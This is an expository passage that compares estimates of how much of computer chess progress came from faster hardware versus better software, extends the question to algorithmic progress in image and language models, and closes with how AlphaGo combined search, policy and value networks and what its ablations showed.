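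Hyatt estimated the hardware gain indirectly. The 1995 version examined 20,000 positions a second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core Intel i7. He reduced the second figure to 22.5 million to allow for the work that parallel processors waste, which left a speedup of a little over 1,000 times, or about ten doublings. To measure the effect of a doubling, he gave the old version half its normal time while its opponents kept theirs, and its rating fell by 76 points. Halving the time again lowered it by another 88. He settled on 80 points per doubling, or 800 in all, and concluded that hardware accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

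The software figure is based on a huge number of games, but the hardware figure is much less certain because Hyatt tested only two of the ten doublings and assumed that the others were worth about the same. He wrote that he didn't particularly trust either figure, the 360 or the 800, but was fairly sure their ratio would hold.

Crafty is also only one program, and the best software had improved more than it had. Two versions of Crafty finished third and fourth in a 1996 microcomputer championship, but by 2010 Rybka led it by about 300 points on the rating lists, or perhaps 200 by Hyatt's reckoning. Don Dailey, another chess programmer, argued in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more* (2010) that the calculation should include the 300 points. He started from Hyatt's interim results, which put Crafty's own gain at 377 points and the hardware speedup at 1,500 times, and he valued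 each doubling of speed at 60 points instead of 80. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Calculation | Software gain | Hardware gain | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt, Crafty alone | 360 | 800 | 69% |
| Hyatt, adding 200 points for Rybka's lead | 560 | 800 | 59% |
| Hyatt, adding 300 points for Rybka's lead | 660 | 800 | 55% |
| Dailey | 677 | 633 | 48% |

The two men also disagreed about which computers to compare. Dailey objected that faster machines than the 90 MHz Pentium were on sale in 1995, whereas the i7 was close to the best available in 2010. He had found that another old program, Rebel, ran only about 100 times faster on a modern processor than on an old one. He attributed Crafty's larger gain of 250 times to its use of 64-bit numbers, which suited modern processors better than the 32-bit PCs of 1995. Hyatt replied that almost everyone in 1995 had used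 an Intel PC, and that choosing rare machines could push the answer either way. The speedup over any 1995 computer would be huge if Deep Blue were the newer machine, but there would be no hardware improvement at all if a Cray T932 supercomputer were the older one.

In an earlier post, *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, Hyatt suspected that the 1995 version would trail by less if every program ran on a 1995 machine. If so, some of the 360 points came from software that helps only at modern speeds.

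### An old program on a new machine

Hyatt had to guess how the old program would have performed on its original machine. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) avoided this by using Rebel 6, which had a published rating from the time. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard machines, had rated it at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had offered a prize for experiments like Hippke's in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

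Hippke ran Rebel on a rented server against Stockfish 13, which was rated 3630. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 points behind, at 2689. With about 200 times the computation, it was rated 274 points higher than on the Pentium. Stockfish on a modern PC was 1,215 points ahead of Rebel on the Pentium, so faster hardware accounted for 23 per cent of that gap.

A match this one-sided is a poor measure because its result depends entirely on 18 draws. Hippke gave a margin of error of 63 points, which by itself allows hardware's share to be anywhere from 17 to 28 per cent. The starting figure is also uncertain. A later edition of the Swedish list, from December 2014, appears in a forum discussion started by Constance, *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, and puts Rebel 6 on the same Pentium at 2306. With that figure, hardware closed 383 of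 the 1,324 points, or 29 per cent. Stockfish's rating came from a different list with different opponents, so it's unclear which starting figure matches it better.

A second experiment covered only eight years. Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that a good PC processor had become about eight times faster over that period. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The two versions were 379 points apart on a rating list that includes many programs, which makes hardware's share 50 per cent. But the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones, put them 631 points apart, which makes the share only 30 per cent. Testing versions against each other therefore seems to have widened the measured gap by two thirds, assuming the conditions were otherwise similar.

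Hippke also found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13, which helps in choosing between the two figures. Eight times the computation is three doublings, and 32 times is five. If the gap was 631 points, the first three doublings closed 63 points each and the last two closed 221 each, which would be very strange because extra computation normally helps less as it accumulates. If the gap was 379 points, the last two closed 95 each, which is still rather high but much easier to believe. So 50 per cent looks like the better estimate of hardware's share. Counting doublings instead of points would give hardware three fifths.

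These games lasted 30 seconds or less each, and Hippke assumed longer ones would give similar results. He thought a useful answer needed at least 100 games. If no game is drawn, 100 games between equal players leave a standard error of five percentage points, or about 35 rating points, so the difference between a half and three fifths is well within the noise.

### A new program on a slow machine

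Other testers gave the faster machine to the older program. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) tested a claim he had heard from two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, that faster computers explained all the progress of the previous ten years. He ran Komodo 8, then at the top of the rating lists, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program from 2006, on a quad-core PC. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 plies on the phone as on the PC, but it still won the match 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

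The match had only six games because Silver entered every move by hand. The standard error of Komodo's 83 per cent score is about 10 percentage points, but a score two standard errors lower would still be a comfortable win, so the match is good evidence against the two players' claim. It doesn't show how much of the progress came from hardware, because Silver didn't measure how much Deep Shredder gained from the faster PC. One reader of the article wondered whether a 2006 program could use a 2014 processor efficiently. If it couldn't, Deep Shredder's real hardware advantage was smaller than 50 to 1.

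In *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion from October 2025, a chess programmer cited a more extreme test. In a 2020 match, Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, played a version of Stockfish that did not yet use a neural network. Both ran on the same hardware, but Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. Stockfish won decisively. The programmer guessed that a single processor had become less than ten times faster between 2005 and 2020, so by this measure better software contributed far more than better hardware.

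*Software vs hardware* (Jouni 2022) quotes a Stockfish developer's estimate that supports the same conclusion. The Stockfish of 2010 or 2011, running on a top processor of the time, would need more than 4,000 times as long to match the Stockfish of 2022 on a top processor of 2022. The developer attributed a factor of about 400 to software and 10 to hardware, so hardware accounts for 28 per cent of the doublings. This was a rough estimate made in an online chat, and it measures how much computation an old program needs to reach modern strength, which is a harder target than the strength it was built for.

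Some participants in the 2025 discussion objected that modern programs depend on memory that older machines didn't have, partly for larger transposition tables. This objection looks weak for the period since 2005. The programmer who cited the Fruit match said he had 2 gigabytes of memory in 2005 and that Stockfish would need no more than 512 megabytes. Hippke reported that changing the memory affected Stockfish's strength by only a few points. The objection is stronger for the 1980s, when a chess computer might have 64 kilobytes for its program and 8 for its data, too little to run Stockfish.

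Hippke had also looked for the slowest machine on which a modern program could match Kasparov, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He played Stockfish 8 against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's, about 2850, at roughly the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop PC processor introduced in 1994. On that evidence, the right program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC three years before Deep Blue did with special chips.

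A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke measured Stockfish's speed on old processors more directly and moved the date to about 1997. PC programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006. The follow-up also shows how much Stockfish lost each time its computation was halved:

| Positions examined per move | Rating at start and end | Average loss per halving |
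|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

By these figures, a flat value of 60 or 80 points per doubling can be badly wrong at either end of the range. The losses are probably too large because they come from self-play, but self-play alone is unlikely to explain the ninefold difference between the top and bottom rows.

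The dates are uncertain, partly because they depend heavily on how much time the program has for each move. Stockfish reaches 2850 in this experiment at about 80,000 positions per move. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 positions a second, so it would need only 13 seconds per move, while a tournament game allows about three minutes. Hippke also warned that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few, and he admitted that keeping memory constant might be unrealistic for very old machines. In addition, Stockfish's rating comes from games between programs, whereas Kasparov earned his against people.

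Even a perfect version of this test would credit software with some gains that depend on fast computers. Programmers now test small changes by playing thousands of quick games, which they couldn't do in the 1990s. A contributor to the 2025 discussion pointed out that someone could take the best program of the time, tune its settings on a modern computer, and beat all the old programs on the old machines. A swap test would count that improvement as pure software progress.

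### The Swedish rating list

Constance had asked the forum for evidence because his artificial intelligence lecturer believed that hardware explained most of the progress in chess. Someone replied with a rating list covering 135,221 games, which can be used to estimate hardware's contribution. The list often rates the same version of a program on two generations of machine, and the difference between the two ratings is how much that program gained from the newer machine. The table averages these differences for every program that appears under the same name and version number on both machines.

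| New machine | Machine it replaced | Programs rated on both | Average gain | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium, 200 MHz | Pentium, 90 MHz | 5 | 80 | 62, 96 |
| AMD K6-2, 450 MHz | Pentium, 200 MHz | 5 | 69 | 34, 105 |
| AMD Athlon, 1.2 GHz | AMD K6-2, 450 MHz | 13 | 90 | 48, 135 |
| Intel four-core, 2.4 GHz | AMD Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 5 | 118 | 106, 129 |

The four steps add up to about 356 points. Rebel 9, one of the best programs on the 90 MHz Pentium, is rated 2340, and Komodo 7 leads the list with 3295 on the four-core machine. Hardware therefore accounts for about 37 per cent of the 955 points between them.

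This estimate avoids two of the weaknesses in the other tests because it uses many programs and the association plays at tournament speed. But it probably understates the gain available from faster hardware, because in 2014 the association was still using a type of machine it had adopted in 2008. Individual ratings are also uncertain by 20 points or more, which helps explain why the gains vary so much between programs.

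The association's yearly top rating is much less informative, because it doesn't separate gains from hardware and gains from software. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that it rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) traced the jump to two simultaneous changes: the association had moved to the four-core machine, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, and had begun testing Rybka 3, a much stronger program than its predecessor. Two other rating lists also rose sharply at about that time without changing their hardware, so at least part of the gain came from Rybka.

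### Fitting the whole record

Grace took the longer record and subtracted a rough estimate of the gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 points a year over four decades. If computers doubled in speed every two years, for example, and each doubling added 50 points, hardware would account for 25 of those 50 points a year. The estimates she used for the gain from a doubling ranged from almost nothing to about 60 points. She called them "very noisy" but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress. Across all six fields she studied, which included Go and factoring large numbers, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the combined gains.

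Her chess estimate covers the whole field instead of one or two programs, but any error in its allowance for hardware becomes an error in the software share. She noticed this problem in an older estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn, that each extra ply adds 200 points. Their figure would have implied almost no software progress from 1978 to 1989, which she found implausible.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave hardware by far the largest share. They collected 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to their ratings:

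rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

Each tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 rating points. Differences in computing power account for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the remaining 12 per cent includes whatever algorithms contributed independently of computing power.

The remaining 12 per cent reflects software only where a program is unusually good or bad for its computing power, and it also includes errors in the ratings, so it does not measure software's share of the progress. In these data, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while computing power grew by 38 per cent a year. If half of each year's gain had come from better software, software and hardware would have improved together, the ratings would still lie close to a straight line, and the regression would attribute nearly all of the improvement to computing power.

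Thompson and his colleagues recognised that a correlation over time doesn't normally establish a cause, so they relied on experiments by engineers in each field, which show that more computing power improves performance. They noted that this argument may be weaker for chess after 1997. Such experiments can also show that computing power helps without showing that it accounts for all 242 points the regression found for a tenfold increase. The tests that held a program fixed give mixed support. Hyatt's 80 points per doubling comes to 266 points for a tenfold increase, slightly more than the regression found, while Rebel's gain in Hippke's test comes to only 119, about half the regression's figure.

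## Why do studies of the same history give such different shares?

In Hippke's test of Rebel, hardware accounted for 23 per cent of the progress in computer chess, while Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in programs' ratings. Both figures can be right. A faster machine adds a different number of rating points to an old program than to a new one, so hardware's share depends on the program, the level of play and the unit of measurement.

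### Four ratings

Two programs and two machines make four combinations. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano and Hippke agreed that a good test would rate all four. Hippke later supplied ratings for three. The fourth, Stockfish 13 on the old machine, has to be estimated.

By Hippke's count, Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move on the Pentium and 17.5 million on the modern server. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 lost about 430 points when its computation fell by the same factor. Subtracting 430 from Stockfish 13's rating gives about 3,200.

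| | Old machine | New machine | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 3200 (estimate) | 3630 | about 430 |
| Gain from software | about 785 | 941 | |

The whole gain, from the top left to the bottom right, is 1,215 points. It splits into three parts:

total gain = hardware effect + software effect + interaction

1,215 = 274 + 785 + 156

The hardware effect is the number of points gained by moving the old program to the new machine, and the software effect is the number gained by replacing the old program with the new one on the old machine. The remaining 156 points are the interaction, which appears only when the new program runs on the new machine.

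If hardware changes first, it gets 274 points, or 23 per cent. If it changes last, it gets 430 points, or 35 per cent, because the interaction is then credited to hardware. A Rebel user would gain the first amount by moving to the new computer, and a Stockfish user would lose the second by going back to the old one.

### Splitting the interaction

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could change. With two causes there are two orders, so hardware gets (274 + 430) / 2 = 352 points, or 29 per cent. This equals the hardware effect plus half the interaction.

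*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used this rule because it has several attractive properties, including that the shares add up to the whole gain and that two causes that contribute equally get equal shares. But the even split is a convention about fairness, and nothing in the history of chess shows that half of those 156 points actually came from hardware.

Hardware's share also depends on how many causes a study counts. Suppose the interaction needs a new machine, new search code and a new evaluation function together. If search and evaluation count as two causes rather than one, hardware gets a third of the interaction instead of half, and its overall share falls from 29 to 27 per cent.

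The estimated rating matters more than either choice. There are at least two other ways to get it:

| How to estimate Stockfish 13 on the old machine | Estimated rating | Interaction | Hardware's share, changed first | Hardware's share, changed last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work down from its rating on the new machine | 3200 | 156 | 23% | 35% | 29% |
| Work up from an even match with Rebel | 3060 | 296 | 23% | 47% | 35% |
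| Use Stockfish 8's speed on an old Pentium | 3540 | −184 | 23% | 7% | 15% |

The second row starts from Hippke's finding that Stockfish 13, examining 20,000 positions per move, was about level with Rebel examining 16 million. That puts Stockfish 13 at about 2689 with 20,000 positions. On Stockfish 8's curve, going up to 90,000 positions adds about 370 points.

The third row replaces the 90,000 figure, which may be too low. At three minutes per move, it works out to 500 positions a second, yet Hyatt's Crafty reached 20,000 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Hippke lists 6,200 for Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz one. At roughly that speed, Stockfish would examine about 1.3 million positions per move and lose only about 90 points. This row probably overstates the old machine's performance, because Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with a neural network, which Stockfish 8 didn't have and which a Pentium would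 presumably run slowly.

So even the sign of the interaction is uncertain. All three rows also apply Stockfish 8's curve to a later program, though these curves differ between programs. Houdini 3 kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 at about one million.

Direct measurement would be better, and researchers have done it for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that ran 2019 solvers on computers from around 1999. The 2019 solvers solved about as many problems on those computers as early-2000s solvers did on 2019 machines, so software and hardware contributed about equally.

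In chess, changing the order of substitution could move hardware's share from 7 to 47 per cent on these estimates, but not to 88 per cent.

### How strong a program has to be

Researchers can avoid rating points by choosing a level of play and measuring how much less computation a new program needs to reach it. The result depends on the level chosen, so Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the new program would be slowed until it only just beat the old program running on the old machine. In the second, the old program would be sped up until it beat the new program running on the new machine.

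Hippke's figures show how far apart the two answers can be. At the strength Rebel reached with 16 million positions per move, Stockfish 13 needed about 800 times less computation. At Rebel's original strength, 274 points lower, Stockfish 8's curve suggests that Stockfish 13 would need about 8,300 positions per move against Rebel's 90,000, a saving of only 11 times. (That estimate inherits the doubt about the 90,000. If Rebel really examined more, the saving was larger.)

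Over a shorter period, the level made little difference. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times its normal computation to match Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about one-thirtieth of its normal computation. Hippke played only ten games to get the second figure, however.

Christiano used Hippke's graphs to estimate what it would have taken to win the 1995 world championship. Modern algorithms would have won it with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. Measured in doublings, hardware accounts for at least 64 per cent of the combined improvement. Software looks far more important if the target is the strength of programs in 2015, because old algorithms hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware. Christiano added that starting from Deep Blue instead of the 1995 champion would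 make the reduction in computation from software much larger.

Machine learning has the same problem. OpenAI defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. It chose the level of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and found that the computation needed to match it had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu tested how much the choice of level matters by estimating how quickly the computation needed to train an image classifier falls at different levels of accuracy. For a model that labels 60 per cent of test images correctly, it halves every 7.7 months. For 88 per cent, it halves every 0.67 months, more than ten times as fast. Easy targets make algorithms look less important because older methods can reach them with moderately more computation.

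### Points, doublings and years

The same experiment can give different shares depending on the unit of measurement. Hardware gave Rebel about 200 times the computation, or 7.6 doublings, and Stockfish's 800-fold advantage is another 9.6. Counted in doublings, hardware accounts for 44 per cent of the progress, compared with 23 per cent in rating points. With the 11-fold saving at Rebel's original strength in place of the 800-fold advantage, hardware's share would be 69 per cent.

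The two units give different results because a doubling isn't worth a fixed number of points, as Stockfish 8's curve shows. Doublings measure how much faster a machine would have to be to make up the difference, which is useful to someone deciding whether to buy computers or hire programmers.

Hippke also argued that a fixed percentage makes no sense without a time period. He put hardware's share at about half over 10 years but 22 per cent over 25. He attributed the fall to diminishing returns from faster hardware, so that software accounts for more of the gap over a long period. The two figures come from different programs, so some of the difference may be particular to Rebel.

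The length of the period can't explain Thompson and colleagues' 88 per cent, though. They covered 62 years, the longest span of any of these studies, and got the highest figure.

### When both causes rise together

That percentage instead measures how well computing power predicts a program's rating, as their results for Go show. They fitted the same kind of line to 104 Go programs and found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with 246 more rating points, almost the same as the 242 they had found in chess. Yet computing power explained only 49 per cent of the variation in Go. The Go programs were scattered more widely around their line, with a typical error of 396 points against 180 in chess.

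A better regression includes the date. It counts a later model's advantage over an earlier one that used the same computation as algorithmic progress, and differences between models from the same year as scale. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers, with the amount of training data as a third cause, and averaged the results over all six orders in which the three causes can be substituted.

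| Starting model and later model | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |

The last row covers the whole history, and the others cover its two halves. Someone who studied only the first half would credit mostly algorithms, and someone who studied only the second would credit mostly scale.

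Ho and colleagues applied the same Shapley method to 231 language models and credited larger models and datasets with 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement. This share also depends on the unit used. They estimated that better algorithms from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more computation, while actual computation grew about a millionfold. Counted in doublings, scale accounts for 58 per cent of the combined gain, just below the bottom of their Shapley range.

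They warned that the gain of 22,000 was an extrapolation and that their data showed no gain that large. They also warned that new algorithms and larger models tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Including the date doesn't fully solve this, because developers choose how much computation and data to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a year in which some laboratories have better algorithms than others. If the laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data, the regression attributes improvements from the algorithms to the data. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the regression overestimates algorithmic progress. In simulations with true algorithmic progress of 45 per cent a year, the regression estimated 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in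 the second.

Whitfill found a hint of the second error in the language-model study. In controlled experiments, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.37, so ten times the data cuts it by 57 per cent. Ho and colleagues' regression gave a power of about −0.04, so the same increase would cut it by only 9 per cent. If extra data helped that little, algorithms would have to explain much more of the progress. Dividing 0.37 by 0.04 suggests that the study overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the low figure to the scale of the models in their data.

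### Learning to use bigger machines

Even perfect data would not settle what counts as software progress and what counts as hardware progress. Christiano divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers had to do the adapting, but it would have helped little without the bigger computers. In the table of four ratings, this third kind of progress adds to the interaction.

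Hippke traced such adaptation to the quick games in which Stockfish's developers test their changes. These games still allow a few million positions per move, and he thought nobody tuned the program for much less. Stockfish's rating on a slow machine therefore reflects a lack of tuning as well as the limits of modern methods. A team that spent years tuning it for a Pentium would presumably raise the estimated rating and shrink the interaction.

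The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy found both kinds of progress when he modernised a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. According to Ho and colleagues, newer training techniques cut its error rate by 60 per cent without changing the model's size, so they would have helped in 1989. But Erdil and Besiroglu report that when he replaced the network with a tiny vision transformer, a modern design, using the same amount of computation, it performed badly. A participant in the online discussion *revisiting algorithmic progress* says that the techniques used to train large models often do worse than older methods on a small scale.

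Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where the 22,000-fold gain in language models had come from. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each change saved. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together cut computation by a factor of only 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped. Including published estimates for changes they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

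They then compared different sizes of model. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended these trends to the amount of computation developers used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the changes. Two changes accounted for 88 per cent of this gain, counted in doublings: the move to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. Both changes save more computation as models get larger.

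So most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the interaction between algorithms and computation. Algorithms get credit for a modest improvement if computation is held at a small scale, but for an enormous one if it is already large. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concluded, from a case-by-case review, that the most important algorithmic advances tended to depend on computation.

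The result also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues described a series of modern models that grow along with computing budgets. Their algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so progress by that comparison is zero.

This is a problem for the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress, which is to subtract the effect of training computation and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists calculate productivity, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Subtraction works if a better algorithm multiplies the value of any amount of computation by the same factor. The paper gives an extreme counterexample in which algorithms help only while computation keeps growing,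 so progress eventually stops if computation stops growing.

### The best model or the cheapest one

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, got both kinds of answer from one dataset. They related the scores of 809 language models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to training computation, release date and developer. Computation accounted for 77 per cent of the best early model's performance and 88 per cent of the best later one's. But the computation required for the smallest model that could reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

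Over the same period, the computation used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold, while algorithmic advances shared by all developers were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase. It follows almost directly from these figures that scale accounts for most of the progress in the best models. Studying how little computation a developer needs to reproduce an old result holds performance constant, which makes the savings from better methods much easier to see.

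*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the second approach. It tracks the least computation that any model has used to reach each level of ability, and finds that this minimum falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is equivalent to a yearly fall by a factor of less than 3. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, says published estimates of the yearly factor range from 3 to 60.

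The gap matters for forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more computers or more human researchers. It could in 49 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

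## What did AlphaGo owe to search, learning and hardware?

Thompson and colleagues found that computing power predicts the ratings of Go programs much less well than those of chess programs. One likely reason is that Go programs improved sharply after two changes of method, in 2006 and in about 2015. The second produced AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016.

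Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position, compared with 35 in chess. (This is David Silver of DeepMind, not the Silver who tested Komodo on a phone.) With perfect move ordering, a four-ply alpha-beta search evaluates 124,999 final positions in Go, about 50 times as many as in chess. Making such a search a thousand times faster adds nearly four plies in chess but only about 2½ in Go.

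Evaluating positions was at least as big a problem. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces, but all Go stones are worth the same. The value of a Go position depends on which groups of stones will survive, and that may not become clear for dozens of moves. Many researchers thought a good evaluation function for Go was out of reach, and without one a full-width search can't reliably compare the positions it finds.

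### Sampling whole games

A program can score a position without an evaluation function by playing the game out from there. It makes quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. If White wins 620 of 1,000 such games, called rollouts, the program scores the position as 62 per cent for White. By 2003, programs using this method alone had reached the level of a weak amateur.

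In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published ways to combine rollouts with a growing tree. In this method, Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the best results so far, plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It adds a new position there.
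3. It plays a rollout from that position to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move it followed on the way.

After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move it has visited most. The search is selective, like Shannon's Type B, but it doesn't permanently discard a move because of a poor initial evaluation. The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing until the program tries it again.

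The new programs were much stronger. In DeepMind's tests, GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, was rated 431, while Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one, but even if each tenfold increase in computing power added 246 points, as Thompson and colleagues found, this would account for only about 370 points of the 1,498-point gap. The rest isn't all due to tree search, because Crazy Stone had also learned from human games which moves experts tend to play.

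### Taking knowledge out of a Go program

Haqiqat and Müller of the University of Alberta tried to separate the effects of knowledge and search in *Analyzing the impact of knowledge and search in Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They used Fuego, a Go program from before the deep-learning era, whose knowledge consisted of weights for simple features of a move, such as its distance from the last stone. They made one version that played the highest-weighted move without searching, and others that searched without this knowledge. Each pair of versions played 100 games.

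The version without knowledge lost 67 games to the version without search when it ran 100 simulations per move, but won 98 when it ran 1,000. Search can therefore make up for missing knowledge, as Berliner's team had suggested with Lotech in chess.

But when both sides searched equally, the version without knowledge won only 7 to 17 per cent of its games against versions with it, a deficit of about 275 to 450 rating points. The version without knowledge usually did worse as both sides searched more. Haqiqat and Müller attribute this to knowledge concentrating the simulations on good moves, so that extra simulations examine those moves more deeply. Fuego usually gave a move played by a professional either most of its simulations or almost none, depending largely on how highly the features rated the move.

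The version "without knowledge" still had some, because its rollouts followed simple rules and small patterns. So the experiment measures the effect of adding more knowledge to a program that already has some.

Haqiqat and Müller also counted how often each version chose the professional's move. Full Fuego matched it 32 per cent of the time with 100 simulations and 30 per cent with 10,000, although more simulations made it far stronger. This is partly because a program that is winning easily picks safe moves that give up points, which a professional wouldn't do. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of strength, at least late in the game.

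### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but replaced simple features with deep neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. DeepMind trained these networks in three stages.

DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online server. The network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. DeepMind also trained a simpler policy for rollouts, which was right only 24 per cent of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

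In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played games against earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games.

The third stage produced the evaluation function that Go programs had lacked, a value network that estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained the network on complete human games, it memorised results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million new games and took one position from each. The finished value network was almost as accurate as rollouts played by the improved policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

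During a game, AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. The policy network guided the choice of moves inside the tree. At each position, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest total of

average result + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that tried this move. Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In this invented example, N is 100:

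| Move | P | n | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.20 | 36 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The next simulation tries B, which looks good but has had few visits. The search skips D for now, but D's bonus grows with N, so a long enough search will reach it.

A stronger policy network didn't always make AlphaGo stronger. Reinforcement learning produced a better network than the original, which was trained on human games, but AlphaGo played better with the original, presumably because people consider a more varied set of moves. DeepMind also tried a larger network that averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It beat the standard network in 69 per cent of games without search, but in only 5 per cent when used in AlphaGo's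 search, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

### Removing AlphaGo's parts

DeepMind rated versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. Each version had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
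| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1517 |

Removing the policy network from the full program lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 813 points, removing rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. Losing the value network therefore weakened AlphaGo the least, even though that network filled the oldest gap in computer Go.

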